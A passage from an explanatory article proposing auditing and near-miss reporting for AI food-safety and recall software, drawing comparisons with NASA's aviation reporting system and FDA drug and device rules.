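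After an outbreak, an outside auditor could check how the software scored the earliest complaints or shipments, as the company's own staff should also do. Where genome matching of bacteria from patients has confirmed the source, the auditor can compare those scores with evidence that doesn't depend on the company's data or the model. Checking several companies this way could also reveal a shared fault that none of them could easily find alone.

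### Learning from near misses

Other industries find shared faults by collecting reports of mistakes, including those that harmed nobody. NASA has run such a system for aviation since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send in reports, and NASA removes their names before publishing anything. The Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't penalise people for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. NASA's role matters because it doesn't regulate airlines and can't punish anyone.

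Medicine relies more on mandatory reporting. A drug company must tell FDA about a serious and unexpected side effect within 15 days of learning about it, even without proof that the drug caused it. The rules for medical devices, which cover some AI software, are a closer match for recall tools. A manufacturer must report a malfunction within 30 days if a recurrence could cause death or serious injury, even if nobody was hurt.

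Food has no equivalent system for reporting software errors. A company that reports dangerous food to FDA's Reportable Food Registry doesn't have to mention that a model gave the food a low score, and it usually doesn't have to report a mistake that it corrected before shipping. The *Listeria* that AI missed at the eastern European plant became public only because Patruno mentioned it. Patruno didn't name the software, so another factory using the same product would not have learned that it was the one that had missed *Listeria*.

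A simple food version could have companies file a short report whenever unsafe food got past their AI, or whenever staff corrected an AI error that would have left unsafe food on sale. The report would give the software's name and version, the hazard, and how the mistake was found. Ten similar reports about the same software in a month would be a good reason to warn all its users.

Companies would worry that patients' lawyers could use the reports against them, and many would report nothing unless the law kept the reports confidential. But full confidentiality would hide evidence from people harmed by the food. A reasonable compromise is to keep reports of near misses confidential, but not reports of errors that made someone ill. NASA makes a similar distinction in aviation, where its promise of confidentiality doesn't cover accidents or crimes.
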